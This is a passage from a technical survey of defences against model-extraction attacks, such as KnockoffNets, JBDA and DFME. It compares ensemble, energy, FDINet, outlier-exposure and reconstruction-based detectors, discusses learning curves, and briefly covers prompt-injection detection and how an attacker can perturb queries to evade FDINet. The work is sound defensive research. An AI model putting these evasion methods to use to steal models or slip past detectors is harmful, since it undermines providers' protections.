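Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi (2021), in *Protecting DNNs from Theft Using an Ensemble of Diverse Models*, use auxiliary outliers differently, to train five models that agree on genuine inputs and disagree on unusual ones. A secret function of the query determines which model answers. An attacker who sends unusual photographs therefore collects contradictory labels, which make it hard to train a clone that follows a consistent rule.

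For N models f₁, …, f_N, the loss combines accuracy with diversity:

E[(1/N) Σᵢ L(fᵢ(x), y)] + λ · E[log Σ_(a<b) exp(cos(f_a(x′), f_b(x′)))].

The cosine measures how similar two models' probabilities are. It is 1 when the probabilities are identical and 0 when each model puts all its probability on a different class. If one model outputs (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) for the kitchen and another outputs (0.1, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1), the cosine is 0.16/0.52, or about 0.31. Minimising the sum of exponentials penalises most heavily the pairs that agree most.

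The choice of model has to be difficult to manipulate, because an attacker who could get all five answers to one image could average them and recover a smooth, learnable signal. Kariyappa and colleagues base the choice on the output of a small network trained on a secret task. The network tends to give the same result for slightly altered copies of an image. They also tested an attacker who sends five heavily distorted versions of each image and averages the answers. Averaging raised the flower clone's accuracy from 30.15% to 54.78%, compared with 69.85% when the target had no defence, but it took five times as many queries. On CIFAR-10, averaging didn't help.

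Most of the protection came from the outliers. In a KnockoffNets attack on the MNIST digit classifier, the clone reached 90.18% accuracy without a defence, 88.04% against five models trained without the diversity loss, and only 51.34% against models trained with it. The target's own accuracy hardly changed. The defence did little against JBDA, because JBDA's queries are genuine inputs with faint perturbations, and the models agree on those. JBDA's clone of the CIFAR-10 model scored about 22% with or without the defence, so the attack was weak there even against an undefended model.

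This design answers every query with the unaltered output of one of its five models. Unlike Adaptive Misinformation, it doesn't flag queries, and it doesn't score the disagreement among the models. Mei and colleagues nevertheless list it among the defences that judge each query with a detector learned from known malicious ones. A provider could turn it into a detector by running all five models and using one minus their average cosine as S(x), but each query would then take five model runs instead of one.

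### Widening an energy gap

Zhang, Hua and colleagues (2023), in *Categorical Inference Poisoning*, do flag single queries, but by energy instead of confidence. The energy score comes from work on out-of-distribution detection that Weitang Liu and colleagues published in 2020. If z₁, …, z_K are the raw class scores that enter the softmax, the energy is

E(x) = −log Σᵢ e^(zᵢ).

A query has low energy when at least one raw score is large, which is typical of images like those in the training set. High energy marks a query as unusual.

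Energy preserves information that the softmax loses. If two queries have raw scores of (8, 5, 5, 5) and (3, 0, 0, 0), the model gives its first class a probability of 87% in both cases, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the softmax. A confidence test therefore can't distinguish the queries. Their energies are −8.14 and −3.14, so a threshold of −5 would pass the first query and flag the second.

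According to Mei and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues use malicious data collected in advance to widen the gap between the energies of malicious and benign queries. One common loss with this effect, also from the 2020 work, adds the following to ordinary cross-entropy:

λ · { E[max(0, E(x) − m_in)²] + E[max(0, m_out − E(x′))²] }.

Here x is a benign training image, x′ is a malicious or outlying one, and m_in and m_out are target levels for their energies. Suppose m_in is −7 and m_out is −2. A benign image at −8.14 is already low enough and adds nothing to the loss. An outlier at −3.14 is 1.14 too low and adds 1.14², or about 1.30, so training raises its energy. Training changes the target model, because the energy is a function of the model's class scores. It reliably widens the gap between benign and malicious energies only for queries that resemble the x′ examples.

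The provider then falsifies the answers to flagged queries, strongly for those with high energy and weakly for the rest. Zhang and colleagues also prepare for an attacker who has many genuine-looking images, whereas the defences by Kariyappa and colleagues assume that the attacker lacks them. If queries pass the energy test but a separate "reliability score" marks them as difficult, the provider gives answers that plant a backdoor in the clone, a hidden behaviour that lets the provider recognise the clone later.

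Zhang and colleagues report that their defence protects better than two older ones. One of these occasionally returns wrong labels as a watermark, and the other distorts the probabilities without changing the top class. But in Mei and colleagues' comparison, a KnockoffNets clone of the CIFAR-10 model had 75.59% accuracy under Zhang and colleagues' defence.

### Distances to typical examples

FDINet is again a binary classifier, but with features designed for this task. Yao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *FDINET*, start by choosing K training images from each class, the ones about which the target model is most confident. These are the anchors. When a query x arrives, the target model predicts a class c for it. The detector then compares the query with each anchor x_(c,j) of that class at several layers of the target model:

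I_j^l = ‖F^l(x) − F^l(x_(c,j))‖,

where F^l(x) stands for the activations in layer l, and the double bars denote ordinary Euclidean distance. For CIFAR-10, 100 anchors and five layers give 500 distances. A small network takes these distances and returns a verdict of malicious or benign. Yao and colleagues train it with the target model's own training images as benign examples and an auxiliary image set as malicious ones. The target model stays as it was.

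Distances at several layers can show that an input is unusual even when the final probabilities don't. If an overconfident model classifies an image of a kitchen as a daisy, the image would still be far from typical daisies in the earlier layers, which respond to edges, textures and shapes.

Yao and colleagues don't raise an alarm on a single query, which they consider too uninformative. Each query contributes a vote of 0 or 1, and the detector averages the votes over a batch from one client. They set the alarm threshold at three standard deviations above the average for benign batches. With batches of 50 queries, the detector caught the following shares of KnockoffNets batches:

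| Target model's task | KnockoffNets batches flagged | Benign batches flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 100% | 0% |
| Skin cancer | 88.7% | 0% |
| Faces | 83.9% | 0.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 80.3% | 4.1% |

DFME and DaST, two similar attacks that use generated images, were easier to catch, at 97.4% to 100% across the four tasks.

FDINet trains a per-query classifier, but these figures measure its performance on batches, so they reveal little about single queries. On traffic signs, Yao and colleagues report that the classifier voted malicious on about 96% of attack queries on average, and on at most 44.2% of benign ones. A detector that acted on each vote separately might flag more than four in ten of a customer's queries. Averaging over a batch hides these errors. If votes on benign queries were independent and 44.2% of them were malicious, a batch of 50 would contain about 22 malicious votes,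 with a standard deviation of 3.5. An alarm on this task requires at least 39, almost five standard deviations more.

An attacker who knows the method can also manipulate the distances it uses. Yao and colleagues gave the attacker a few of the target's training images and a public network for computing activations. The attacker adjusted each photograph slightly until its activations resembled those of an anchor. Against the CIFAR-10 detector, this reduced the detection of KnockoffNets from 80.3% to 51.3% with one public network and to 32.1% with another.

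### Attack data and stand-ins

Mei and colleagues criticize Adaptive Misinformation, the ensemble and Categorical Inference Poisoning for using small, narrow sets of malicious queries, but neither Adaptive Misinformation nor the ensemble learns from attack queries. Kariyappa and colleagues say they use auxiliary data because they don't know in advance which images an attacker will send.

For KnockoffNets, however, there is little difference between attack data and stand-ins. To protect a flower classifier, Kariyappa and Qureshi trained on indoor scenes as outliers and simulated the attack with ImageNet. Two years later, Kariyappa and colleagues did the reverse, training on ImageNet and simulating the attack with indoor scenes. Detection depends on how closely the training outliers resemble the attacker's images, whether they are called attack data or stand-ins.

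By that standard, two of the designs were tested under quite favourable conditions. The classifier in *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* was trained on ImageNet photographs and tested on others from ImageNet, although it did equally well on OpenImages. Yao and colleagues say their defender has no prior knowledge of the attacker's method, but for three of their four tasks (all except faces), the auxiliary set came from the same collection as the KnockoffNets queries. The individual images didn't overlap, but pictures from one collection often share a recognisable look, which a detector can learn instead of anything about attacks.

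| Design | Training data in the malicious role | Target model retrained? | Usable with hard labels? | What it flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary classifier on ResNet features | simulated attack: ImageNet photographs | no | yes | single queries |
| Adaptive Misinformation | stand-ins: auxiliary outliers | yes, plus a second model | yes | single queries |
| Ensemble of Diverse Models | stand-ins: auxiliary outliers | yes, as five models | yes | nothing |
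| Categorical Inference Poisoning | malicious data collected in advance, according to Mei and colleagues | yes, to widen the energy gap | yes, for detection | single queries |
| FDINet | public images, mostly from the simulated attacker's source | no | yes | batches |

A provider that shows customers only the winning class (a hard label) can still use the full probabilities internally to detect unusual queries, although Yao and colleagues list Adaptive Misinformation and the ensemble as unable to support hard labels. The provider can also still return false answers, since a class can be wrong even when its probabilities are hidden. When Kariyappa and colleagues tested the ensemble with hard labels, the accuracy of a KnockoffNets clone on CIFAR-10 fell from 73.64% to 54.98%.

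Retraining matters more in practice. A provider can add a separate classifier to a finished model and update it whenever new attack queries are found. With outlier exposure, the provider has to retrain the target model to learn from new outliers, then check that customers still get good answers. This is a nuisance for a small image classifier but could be prohibitive for a large commercial model.

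Stand-ins may still not cover the queries a detector later receives. Xie and colleagues argue that classifiers built on features or confidence scores are less effective on out-of-distribution samples. Wu, Ye and colleagues (2024) argue in *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that the outliers researchers prepare often differ from those a model later receives, and that this limits how well such detectors generalise.

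### From images to prompts

Most of these designs don't carry over easily to a chatbot. The confidence test, the energy score and the diversity loss all assume a fixed list of classes. A language model gives probabilities for the next word or part of a word, and its confidence depends largely on how predictable the continuation is. It may be much more confident on an attacker's arithmetic problem than on a customer's poem. FDINet also needs classes, because it uses the predicted class to pick its anchors. Yao and colleagues believe their method can transfer to language models, but their experiments cover only images.

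The plain binary classifier needs the least adaptation. Its features φ(x) become an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model uses to represent a text's content and style, and the rest of the procedure is unchanged. A classifier could still tell Khilar's disguised mathematics problems apart from real users' messages, which suggests that this approach can work well when attack prompts have a distinctive style. A simple text search would work just as well for a fixed instruction like the one in Alibaba's campaign, until the attacker changed the wording.

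The main danger in training on prompts is that the classifier can lower its cross-entropy loss by using any feature that separates the two sets, even one unrelated to copying a model. If the malicious prompts are mostly mathematics and the benign ones are a random sample of traffic, the classifier will learn to treat mathematics as suspicious. A provider can prevent this by matching the sets by topic, so that each malicious mathematics prompt has a benign counterpart. In Google's case, the provider could pair questions that contain the odd instruction about the language of the "thinking content" with similar questions that don't, so that the instruction is the main difference left to learn.

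Matching has a price, which is visible in the ideal ratio. For a prompt x on topic k,

p_a(x) / p_b(x) = [p_a(k) / p_b(k)] · [p_a(x | k) / p_b(x | k)].

The first bracket compares how often attackers and benign customers raise the topic, and the second compares how they write about it. Suppose mathematics makes up 40% of attack prompts and 4% of benign ones. The first bracket is then 10, so the topic alone makes every mathematics prompt look ten times more suspicious. Matching removes this factor. Students and engineers no longer trigger alarms just by asking about mathematics, but the provider loses real evidence. If attackers copy their mathematics prompts from ordinary users, the second bracket is close to 1, and the topic was the only evidence in a single prompt.

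## How the number of known attack queries affects detection

Mei and colleagues write that the performance of detectors trained on known malicious queries is "not guaranteed" when those queries are "limited in scale and coverage". They attribute these limits to the cost of collecting the queries. Scale is the number of known attack queries, and coverage is the share of future attack traffic that resembles any of them. Mei and colleagues treat the two shortages together, but a provider has to remedy them differently. A provider that already has a million queries from one attack may improve its detector far more by adding twenty queries of a kind it has never seen than by adding another million from the same attack.

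The claim is modest if taken literally, because no detector comes with a guarantee. Mei and colleagues propose a detector that needs no known attack queries, but it relies on what they call a fundamental assumption, that benign queries on the whole resemble the target model's training data more closely than malicious ones do. A provider needs to know how much detection it loses when its set of known attack queries is small or narrow.

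### The missing experiment

Measuring how the number of known attack queries affects detection would require training the same detector on attack sets of different sizes and testing each version on the same queries. Mei and colleagues didn't do this. They varied the length of their detector's window, the formula for its score and the attack, and they simulated an attacker who mixes in benign-looking images. When they tested detection by itself, they compared their method with three others: the target model's confidence, its energy, and PRADA, which checks whether the distances between an account's queries follow a normal distribution. None of the three learns from malicious queries, so the comparison doesn't test the detectors they criticise.

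Other studies of extraction have the same gap. Yao and colleagues varied FDINet's alarm threshold from 0.2 to 0.8 and its batch size from 2 to 128 queries, but kept the auxiliary images for each task fixed. Liu, Zhao and colleagues varied the attacker's budget, which changes what the clone learns but not the detector. Liu, Guo and Dong set their threshold using only benign traffic, since they expect most defenders to have no labelled attack examples. No one seems to have published a learning curve for an extraction detector, meaning a plot of its detection rate against the number of known attack queries.

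The closest parallel concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into a language model's input. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) tests a classifier that judges single prompts. On 811 attacks and 418 benign prompts, the classifier caught 65.7% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 24 benign prompts. In repeated runs, it missed only kinds of attack that were absent from its training data, including obfuscation, which disguises the wording, and payload splitting, which breaks an instruction into pieces.

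The test data contained 480 prompts of those two types. Moving 24 of them into the training set gave an accuracy of 96.5% on the rest and the benign prompts, compared with 75.4% on the original test. The two test sets differ, so the gap only roughly measures the gain. Moving more, up to 120, made no clear difference.

The learning curve is steep at first and then flat. The initial rise may be steeper than a provider would see in practice, because the 24 examples were a random sample from the same collection as the test prompts. The first few prompts captured from a real campaign may resemble its later ones much less. Prompt injections also contain instructions that ordinary users have little reason to write, whereas many extraction queries are ordinary requests.

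### Estimation error and coverage error

Suppose that future attack queries come from several attack families. If family k has the query distribution p_k and makes up a share π_k of attack traffic, the attack distribution is the mixture

p_a(x) = Σ_k π_k p_k(x).

Let r_k be the share of family k's queries that the detector flags at some fixed false positive rate. The overall true positive rate is then

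TPR = Σ_k π_k r_k.

Estimation error is the detection a provider loses because it has too few examples of a known attack family, and it shrinks as the provider collects more of them. Coverage error is the detection the provider loses on families missing from its known attack set. More examples of known families reduce this error only if the missing family shares features with them. Neither error includes the loss from attack queries that look exactly like benign ones, which no amount of data can separate.

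In the following invented example, family A makes up 50% of future attack traffic, B 30% and C 20%. The provider starts with a detector trained only on A.

| Detector | A caught | B caught | C caught | All attack queries caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on A | 95% | 40% | 5% | 60.5% |
| Trained on much more of A | 99% | 40% | 5% | 62.5% |
| Trained on A and a few examples of B | 95% | 80% | 5% | 72.5% |

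The first total is 0.5 × 95% + 0.3 × 40% + 0.2 × 5% = 60.5%. Even a perfect detection rate on A would raise it only to 63%. Better detection of family k can raise the total by at most π_k(1 − r_k), which here is 2.5 percentage points for A, 18 for B and 19 for C.

The small gain on A could also require much more data. In much of learning theory, estimation error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples. If the misses on A followed that rule, cutting them from 5% to 1% would take 25 times as much data. A provider with 10,000 queries from A would need 250,000 to gain two percentage points overall. The extra queries would be easy to collect if A consists of public photographs, but much harder if analysts have to identify each one in real traffic.

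By contrast, if a provider had so few examples of A that it caught only half of that family, raising that rate to 95% would add 22.5 points to overall detection, more than perfect detection of B could add. More examples therefore help most when a provider has few, and when they come from the most common family.

The table's figures hold only if examples of B leave the detector's performance on A unchanged. If they lowered the detection rate on A from 95% to 85%, the provider would lose 5 of the 12 points it gained. The figures also hold only if attackers don't react. An attacker who uses only family C keeps 95% of the answers against all three detectors, so other attackers have good reason to switch to C. If everyone using A did so, the last detector's overall rate would fall from 72.5% to 27.5%. A high average detection rate across today's attacks therefore doesn't protect against an attacker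 who can choose among families, and Mei and colleagues' caveat "not guaranteed" applies most strongly to this case.

Counting attack families by name can overstate the problem. ActiveThief, like KnockoffNets, draws its queries from a pool of existing images, but picks the most informative ones. Yao and colleagues found the two attacks' features too similar to distinguish, because both attacks used the same image collection. Examples of one attack therefore probably cover the other. Conversely, a large number of prompts can cover very little, as with the 151 million exchanges from Alibaba that shared a fixed instruction.

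### A bound on the error for future attacks

Learning theorists study a similar problem under the name of domain adaptation, in which a classifier trains on one distribution and has to work on another. The standard result comes from Shai Ben-David and colleagues, in 2010. In the compact form given in *Generalizing to unseen domains via distribution matching* (2019), it is

R_T(h) ≤ R_S(h) + d(S, T) + λ.

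S is the mixture of benign queries and known attacks, and T is the mixture of benign queries and future attacks. An extraction detector h has error rate R_S(h) on S and R_T(h) on T.

The term d(S, T) measures how different the two mixtures are, relative to the classifiers under consideration. Any two of these classifiers disagree at some rate on S and at some rate on T, and d is the largest gap between those two rates over all pairs. (Some versions define d as twice this gap and halve it in the bound.) The last term, λ, is the lowest total error on S and T that any single one of these classifiers could achieve.

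In the invented example, if half of all queries are malicious and the false positive rate is 1%, the detector trained on A has an error rate of (1% + 5%)/2 = 3% on known data and (1% + 39.5%)/2 = 20.25% on future data. Training on many more examples of A lowers the error on known data to 1%, but the error on future data only to 19.25%. Since d and λ don't depend on which detector the provider trains, they must add up to at least 19.25 − 1 = 18.25 percentage points, and more examples of A can't reduce them.

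More data on A affects only R_S(h). A provider can only estimate this error rate, because its sample is finite. The bound for finite samples therefore includes a factor for estimation error, which *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) describes as made up of classifier complexity and sample size. This factor grows with the flexibility of the classifier and shrinks as the sample grows, so a simple classifier on good features needs fewer attack queries than a large network trained from scratch.

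Adding examples of B makes S more like T and so reduces d, but it may not reduce the remaining term, λ. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) points out that when λ is large, no classifier does well on both S and T, and training on S can't be expected to produce a good classifier for T. If future attackers copy the prompts of real users, any detector that reads only single prompts makes many errors on T, so λ is large however many examples the provider collects.

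A provider can estimate a quantity related to d by training a classifier to tell the two distributions apart. If the provider catches a few dozen queries from a new campaign and a classifier can't distinguish them from the known attack set, they probably add little to that set. If the classifier can distinguish them, the existing detector may still catch them, because two kinds of attack can differ from each other and both differ from benign traffic. Estimating λ usually requires labelled examples from the future distribution, which are unavailable for an attack that nobody has caught. The bound is therefore more useful for showing which kind of data would help than for certifying a detector.

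*Domain-Specific Risk Minimization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) extends the result to several sources of training data. One term in its bound depends on how closely a weighted mixture of the sources can approximate the new distribution. If a provider knows A and B, and future attacks are 70% A and 30% B, some mixture matches them exactly, even if the provider's own set has them in other proportions. Family C may lie outside every mixture of A and B. To reduce this term, the provider needs diverse data or strong augmentation (altering existing examples to add variety).

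*Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion about auxiliary outliers, proving that a more diverse set lowers an upper bound on the detector's error. It also notes that diverse outliers are expensive to collect, a complaint similar to that of Mei and colleagues. Lowering the bound makes better detection more plausible, but the actual error may not fall.

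### When a few outliers are enough

Researchers in anomaly detection have measured the learning curves that extraction research lacks. In *Exposing Outlier Exposure*, Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2022) treated one class of images, such as aeroplanes, as normal and the other classes in the benchmark as anomalies. They trained a binary classifier to separate the normal class from random images, and varied the number of random images from one to the whole collection. The random images came from classes outside the benchmark, so the classifier was not trained on the kinds of anomaly it had to detect.

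With 30 classes from ImageNet, about 256 random images were enough for the classifier to beat the best earlier method, which had an AUROC of 91.6%. With the full collection, the classifier reached 97.7%. This contradicts the common belief that a classifier needs a vast number of outliers to learn what is abnormal.

For a provider with only a handful of known attack queries, another design in the same experiments is more suitable. Hypersphere classification trains a network φ to place normal images near the origin and outliers far from it. A normal image contributes ‖φ(x)‖² to the loss, and an outlier contributes

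−log(1 − e^(−‖φ(x)‖²)).

An outlier at a squared distance of 0.1 adds 2.35 to the loss, while one at 3 adds only 0.05. The network has to map normal images close together, so it learns something about normality even with very few outliers. The ordinary classifier began to outperform this design at 8 outliers on CIFAR-10 and at about 32 on ImageNet.

When the set of known attack queries is very small, detection depends a lot on which queries happen to be in it. Liznerski and colleagues searched for the best and the worst single outlier for each of ten ImageNet classes. The binary classifier's average AUROC was 75.5% when trained with the best outlier and 26.3%, far below chance, when trained with the worst. The worst outliers often had colours similar to the normal images. A provider couldn't run this search, because it relied on the test anomalies, but can expect similar variation if it builds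 a detector on one or two captured queries.

These small sets succeeded partly because they were varied. The random images for the ImageNet test came from a collection of roughly 22,000 classes, excluding the thousand best known, so 256 of them show nearly 256 different things. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a small set can be enough, but weak evidence that this holds for a set with little variety. Liznerski and colleagues also varied the number of outlier classes and found that performance rose with more classes, although even one worked fairly well.

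In an earlier paper, *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) separated the effect of the outlier data's size from that of its diversity. When they gave a CIFAR-10 classifier outliers from 10 classes of CIFAR-100, the average AUPR was 78.5%. It rose to 85.1% with 30 classes and 85.3% with 50, after which more classes barely helped. Size mattered less, as detection hardly suffered when they used only 50,000 images from a collection of 80 million.

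The source of the outliers made a large difference. CIFAR-10 images hardly helped a CIFAR-100 classifier, and copies of the training images with added noise didn't help because the network memorised the noise pattern and got no better at detecting other anomalies. In a test on CIFAR-10, outliers from an image generator raised FPR95 (with anomalies as the positive class) from 32.3% without outliers to 37.3%, while real, diverse images lowered it to 11.8%. A provider could therefore add many noisy or generated images to its attack set without improving its detector.

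The outliers used in training don't always have to resemble the anomalies. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a house-number classifier with photographs of ordinary scenes as outliers, and it then recognised emojis and letters from street signs as unusual. For text, they used Wikipedia sentences as outliers, and the false positive rate at the threshold that catches 90% of anomalies fell from 43.5% to 0.8% for a question classifier and from 74.9% to 27.3% for a film-review classifier. Editing the outliers to look more like the normal text helped, because otherwise the network could separate the two by a superficial cue and learn little else.

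Liznerski and colleagues also found cases where a few outliers were not enough. The detectors needed more outliers when the normal set combined many classes and only one class was treated as anomalous. On photographs of manufactured objects with small defects, such as damaged screws, adding random images made almost no difference, because a picture of a cat or a truck contains very little information about what a scratch looks like. Hypersphere classification stayed at an AUROC of about 70% on these photographs, while the best methods for that task reached about 99%.

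A good pretrained network can reduce the need for outliers. CLIP, a network trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions, reached 98.5% on CIFAR-10 without any outliers or training on normal images, and 99.6% after training with both. But on handwritten digits it scored 59.0% without this training and 96.0% with it. Even a strong pretrained network may therefore need examples when its pretraining didn't prepare it for the inputs it has to judge.

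### When labelled attacks make detection worse

*Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection* (Ye, Chen and Zheng, 2021) found that training a detector on labelled examples of an anomaly, such as an attack, can make it worse. The paper compared detectors trained only on normal data with versions that also learned from one labelled class of anomaly, and measured how many anomalies of every class each version caught at a fixed false positive rate. The comparison covered six models and three datasets.

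The clearest case used radio spectrum measurements, in which the anomalies were different kinds of unauthorised transmission. After training on one kind (NB-10ms), the detector caught over 93% of that kind and of a similar one, compared with almost none before. Its detection of two dissimilar kinds fell by more than 50%, which a test on NB-10ms alone would have missed.

The harm depended on how closely the labelled anomalies resembled normal data. When the normal class was tops from a collection of clothing images, training on shirts as the labelled anomalies improved detection of similar items such as pullovers, but detection of dissimilar items such as boots either stayed the same or became much worse. Training on sneakers, which do not resemble tops, raised detection of sneakers, sandals, boots and bags to 80% or more and left detection of the other classes roughly unchanged. Ye and colleagues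 think that anomalies close to the normal data change the scoring function more, with uneven effects on other data.

Mixing shirts and sneakers in the training set improved overall performance, but the detector became worse at catching trousers at all three mixing ratios tested. Adding a second family therefore doesn't reliably reverse the loss in detection of a third.

*Reimagining Anomalies* (2024) reports a similar problem with plain binary classifiers. In tests with coloured digits, a classifier trained with a broad set of unrelated images as outliers had an AUROC of 98%, while one trained on only a subset of the true anomalies, such as blue digits, had an AUROC of 75%. The second classifier gave sensible results for a blue zero but not for a cyan five or a yellow eight. Real anomalies were worse training data in this case because they were less varied than the unrelated images.

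Training on broad outliers can also make the model less accurate. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) reports that outlier exposure improved detection on most benchmarks with new kinds of object, but significantly reduced the model's accuracy on its own task and on altered versions of familiar images. Hendrycks and colleagues had avoided most of the drop in accuracy on the model's own task by choosing a suitable weight for the outlier term in the training loss. The drop on altered images also matters to a provider, because legitimate customers send photographs with odd lighting, backgrounds and resolutions.

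### Which results apply to extraction queries

The encouraging results should carry over best to a specialised image model attacked with unrelated photographs. Benign queries to a flower classifier are nearly as uniform as the single normal class in Liznerski and colleagues' tests, and KnockoffNets queries are as varied as the anomalies in those tests. A few hundred public images from many sources may well be enough, so the effort of collecting attack data is a poor reason to reject such a detector. A model that recognises hundreds of everyday objects is closer to their test with many normal classes, so its detector would need more outliers. Extra outliers won't help where attackers and customers photograph the same things.

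JBDA's faint perturbations are more like the manufacturing defects. Yao and colleagues found that FDINet, trained on ordinary photographs, still flagged about 90% of JBDA batches aimed at the CIFAR-10 model. One would expect random photographs to teach a detector little about such faint perturbations, so FDINet's multi-layer features or its batch voting might explain the result.

A provider can also generate JBDA examples, but they are the kind of near-normal training data that caused problems for Ye and colleagues. The provider should check that the new detector still catches unrelated photographs as often as the old one did. If it doesn't, the provider can keep both scores and flag a query when either exceeds its threshold. If each threshold is set to flag 0.5% of benign queries, the two together flag at most 1%, but each detector has a stricter threshold than it would have alone.

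Ye and colleagues' result probably matters less for chatbots than it first appears. Many known attack prompts resemble benign ones, which is the risky condition. But Ye and colleagues measured harm relative to a detector trained only on normal data, and such detectors do so poorly on single extraction prompts that there is little performance to lose. Ordinary coverage error is the greater concern, because a classifier trained on one lab's mathematics prompts may have learned nothing useful about another lab's coding tasks.

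When a campaign repeats a distinctive instruction, the prompt-injection result is a better guide. A few dozen examples may be enough to recognise the instruction. Another hundred million would mostly repeat them, so the provider gains more by finding campaigns with different wording. For traffic that a lab relays from its own unsuspecting customers, λ may be so large that no number of labelled prompts makes a per-query detector useful.

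Mei and colleagues' claim would not be difficult to test directly. Researchers could train one detector design on 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 attack queries, drawn from one, two and four families, and measure its detection rate at a fixed false positive rate. They would test each version on new queries from the families it was trained on and from a family withheld from all versions. Because small sets vary so much in quality, they would repeat every run with several random draws. If the main problem is scale, detection of the known families should still be rising at 10,000 queries. If the main problem is coverage, detection of the withheld family should improve with the number of families and hardly at all with the number of queries. No one has yet measured these curves, so it is not known how many known attack queries a detector needs, or of which kinds.

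## Detecting attacks unlike those in the training set

A provider rarely knows which attack will come next, so a useful detector has to flag queries unlike the malicious examples it learned from. To test this, Xie and colleagues trained two detectors, outlier exposure and the ensemble of diverse models, using public images as the malicious examples. They then measured how well each one recognised three attacks that had supplied none of those images. They also proposed their own detector, SAME, which learns only from benign images.

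### Three attacks the detectors had not seen

One target model classified MNIST digits. Its outliers came from KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters, and the KnockoffNets attacker queried it with EMNIST-digits, another collection of handwritten digits. The other target model classified CIFAR-10 photographs. Its outliers came from Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs, and the KnockoffNets attacker queried it with CIFAR-100. Xie and colleagues computed the ensemble's score from how much its models disagreed.

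Each cell below lists the AUROC and then the FPR95, with malicious queries as the positive class. The attacker sent 1,000 queries to the MNIST model and 6,000 to the CIFAR-10 model.

| Target | Detector | JBDA | KnockoffNets | DFME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Outlier exposure | 58.70% / 84.60% | 91.78% / 43.60% | 100% / 0% |
| MNIST | Ensemble | 66.06% / 79.60% | 86.01% / 64.20% | 100% / 0% |
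| MNIST | SAME | 93.30% / 27.40% | 99.37% / 1.30% | 100% / 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Outlier exposure | 74.53% / 64.37% | 77.38% / 60.77% | 74.02% / 44.30% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ensemble | 73.59% / 71.35% | 71.72% / 72.52% | 80.35% / 49.72% |
| CIFAR-10 | SAME | 80.89% / 56.68% | 84.03% / 43.98% | 97.64% / 12.52% |

On MNIST, outlier exposure did worse the closer an attack's queries were to genuine digits. DFME's generator has no examples to imitate, so its images need not look like handwriting. KnockoffNets sent real digits from a different dataset, and JBDA sent genuine MNIST digits with slight alterations. Training on Japanese characters makes a model less confident on strokes that form no digit, but JBDA's altered images still form digits. The AUROC for JBDA was 58.70%, which means that a random benign digit was scored as more suspicious than a random JBDA query about 41% of the time.

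This order disappears on CIFAR-10, where outlier exposure scored between 74% and 77% on all three attacks. Tiny ImageNet consists of photographs, so training on it may have done little to help the model recognize DFME's synthetic images. How different images look to a person also doesn't reliably predict how well a network can distinguish them from normal inputs. When Mei and colleagues sent pictures of clothing to a digit classifier, its confidence alone separated them from genuine digits with an AUROC of 98.65%, but the AUROC was only 59.90% when they sent digits to a clothing classifier.

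The target model's low accuracy may explain part of the weak CIFAR-10 results. With outlier exposure, it was only 80.83%, and a model that misclassifies nearly one image in five is probably unsure about many genuine ones. Mei and colleagues used a target with 94.27% accuracy and no outlier training, and its confidence separated CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 images with an AUROC of 89.14%, higher than both outlier exposure and SAME in the table. The comparison is rough because the experiments used different architectures and query selection methods, but it suggests that improving the target model can help detection as much as improving the detector.

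When the attacker sent 4,000 queries to the MNIST model instead of 1,000, eight of the nine AUROCs changed by less than 1.5 points. A longer attack doesn't help a per-query detector, because the detector never combines its results across queries.

### Detection by reconstruction

SAME does not require choosing outliers. Its main component is a masked autoencoder, a network that is given an image with parts hidden and learns to reproduce the whole. Xie and colleagues train it on the target model's own training images by minimising the average of ‖x − x̂‖², where x is the original and x̂ the reconstruction. The network learns to reconstruct images of that kind better than others, so a large error suggests an unusual query.

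Reconstruction error misses JBDA queries because the autoencoder reconstructs a slightly altered photograph about as well as a genuine one. Xie and colleagues therefore add an auxiliary model with the target's architecture and train it on reconstructed images to match the target's predictions on the originals. The two models' predictions tend to agree on benign queries but diverge on JBDA queries, because the target receives the perturbed image and the auxiliary model receives only its reconstruction.

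The score combines the two signals:

S(x) = α‖x − x̂‖² + (1 − α)‖F(x) − F_aux(x̂)‖²,

where F is the target model, F_aux is the auxiliary model and α sets the balance. The following numbers are invented, with α at 0.5.

| Query | Reconstruction error | Difference in predictions | S(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine photograph | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Photograph of an unrelated subject | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
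| Genuine photograph altered by JBDA | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.13 |

A threshold of 0.03 would flag both attack queries. If α were 1, the altered photograph would score the same as the genuine one. A provider therefore needs some idea of which attacks to expect before choosing α, even though training requires no attack queries.

Xie and colleagues tested each part of the score separately. On MNIST, reconstruction error alone did about as well as the full score, but on CIFAR-10 the full score did better than either part. Training the autoencoder for longer widened the gap in reconstruction error between genuine images and those from KnockoffNets and DFME. It didn't widen the gap for JBDA, because the autoencoder also got better at reconstructing JBDA's altered images.

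SAME's largest gain was on JBDA against MNIST, where it scored 93.30%. On CIFAR-10 it scored only about 81% against the same attack, and catching 95% of the attack queries would mean flagging 57% of benign ones. For KnockoffNets on CIFAR-10, the paper's text gives an AUROC of 92.53%, but its table gives 84.03%. The lower figure is more plausible because the table also gives 83.84% for an attack with 10,000 queries.

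SAME also leaves the target model unchanged. The target's accuracy was 83.28% with SAME, compared with 80.83% under outlier exposure and 80.37% under the ensemble. SAME doesn't train on malicious queries, so defenders don't need to collect them. Its performance depends on how well the target's training images represent what customers send.

### An attack family missing from the training data

Outlier exposure fails on JBDA, an attack family absent from its training data. A plain binary classifier can fail in the same way because of the ratio it learns. Let p_known be the distribution of known attack queries and p_new that of a new family. Training pushes the classifier's score towards p_known(x)/p_b(x), but the provider needs p_new(x)/p_b(x) to detect the new family.

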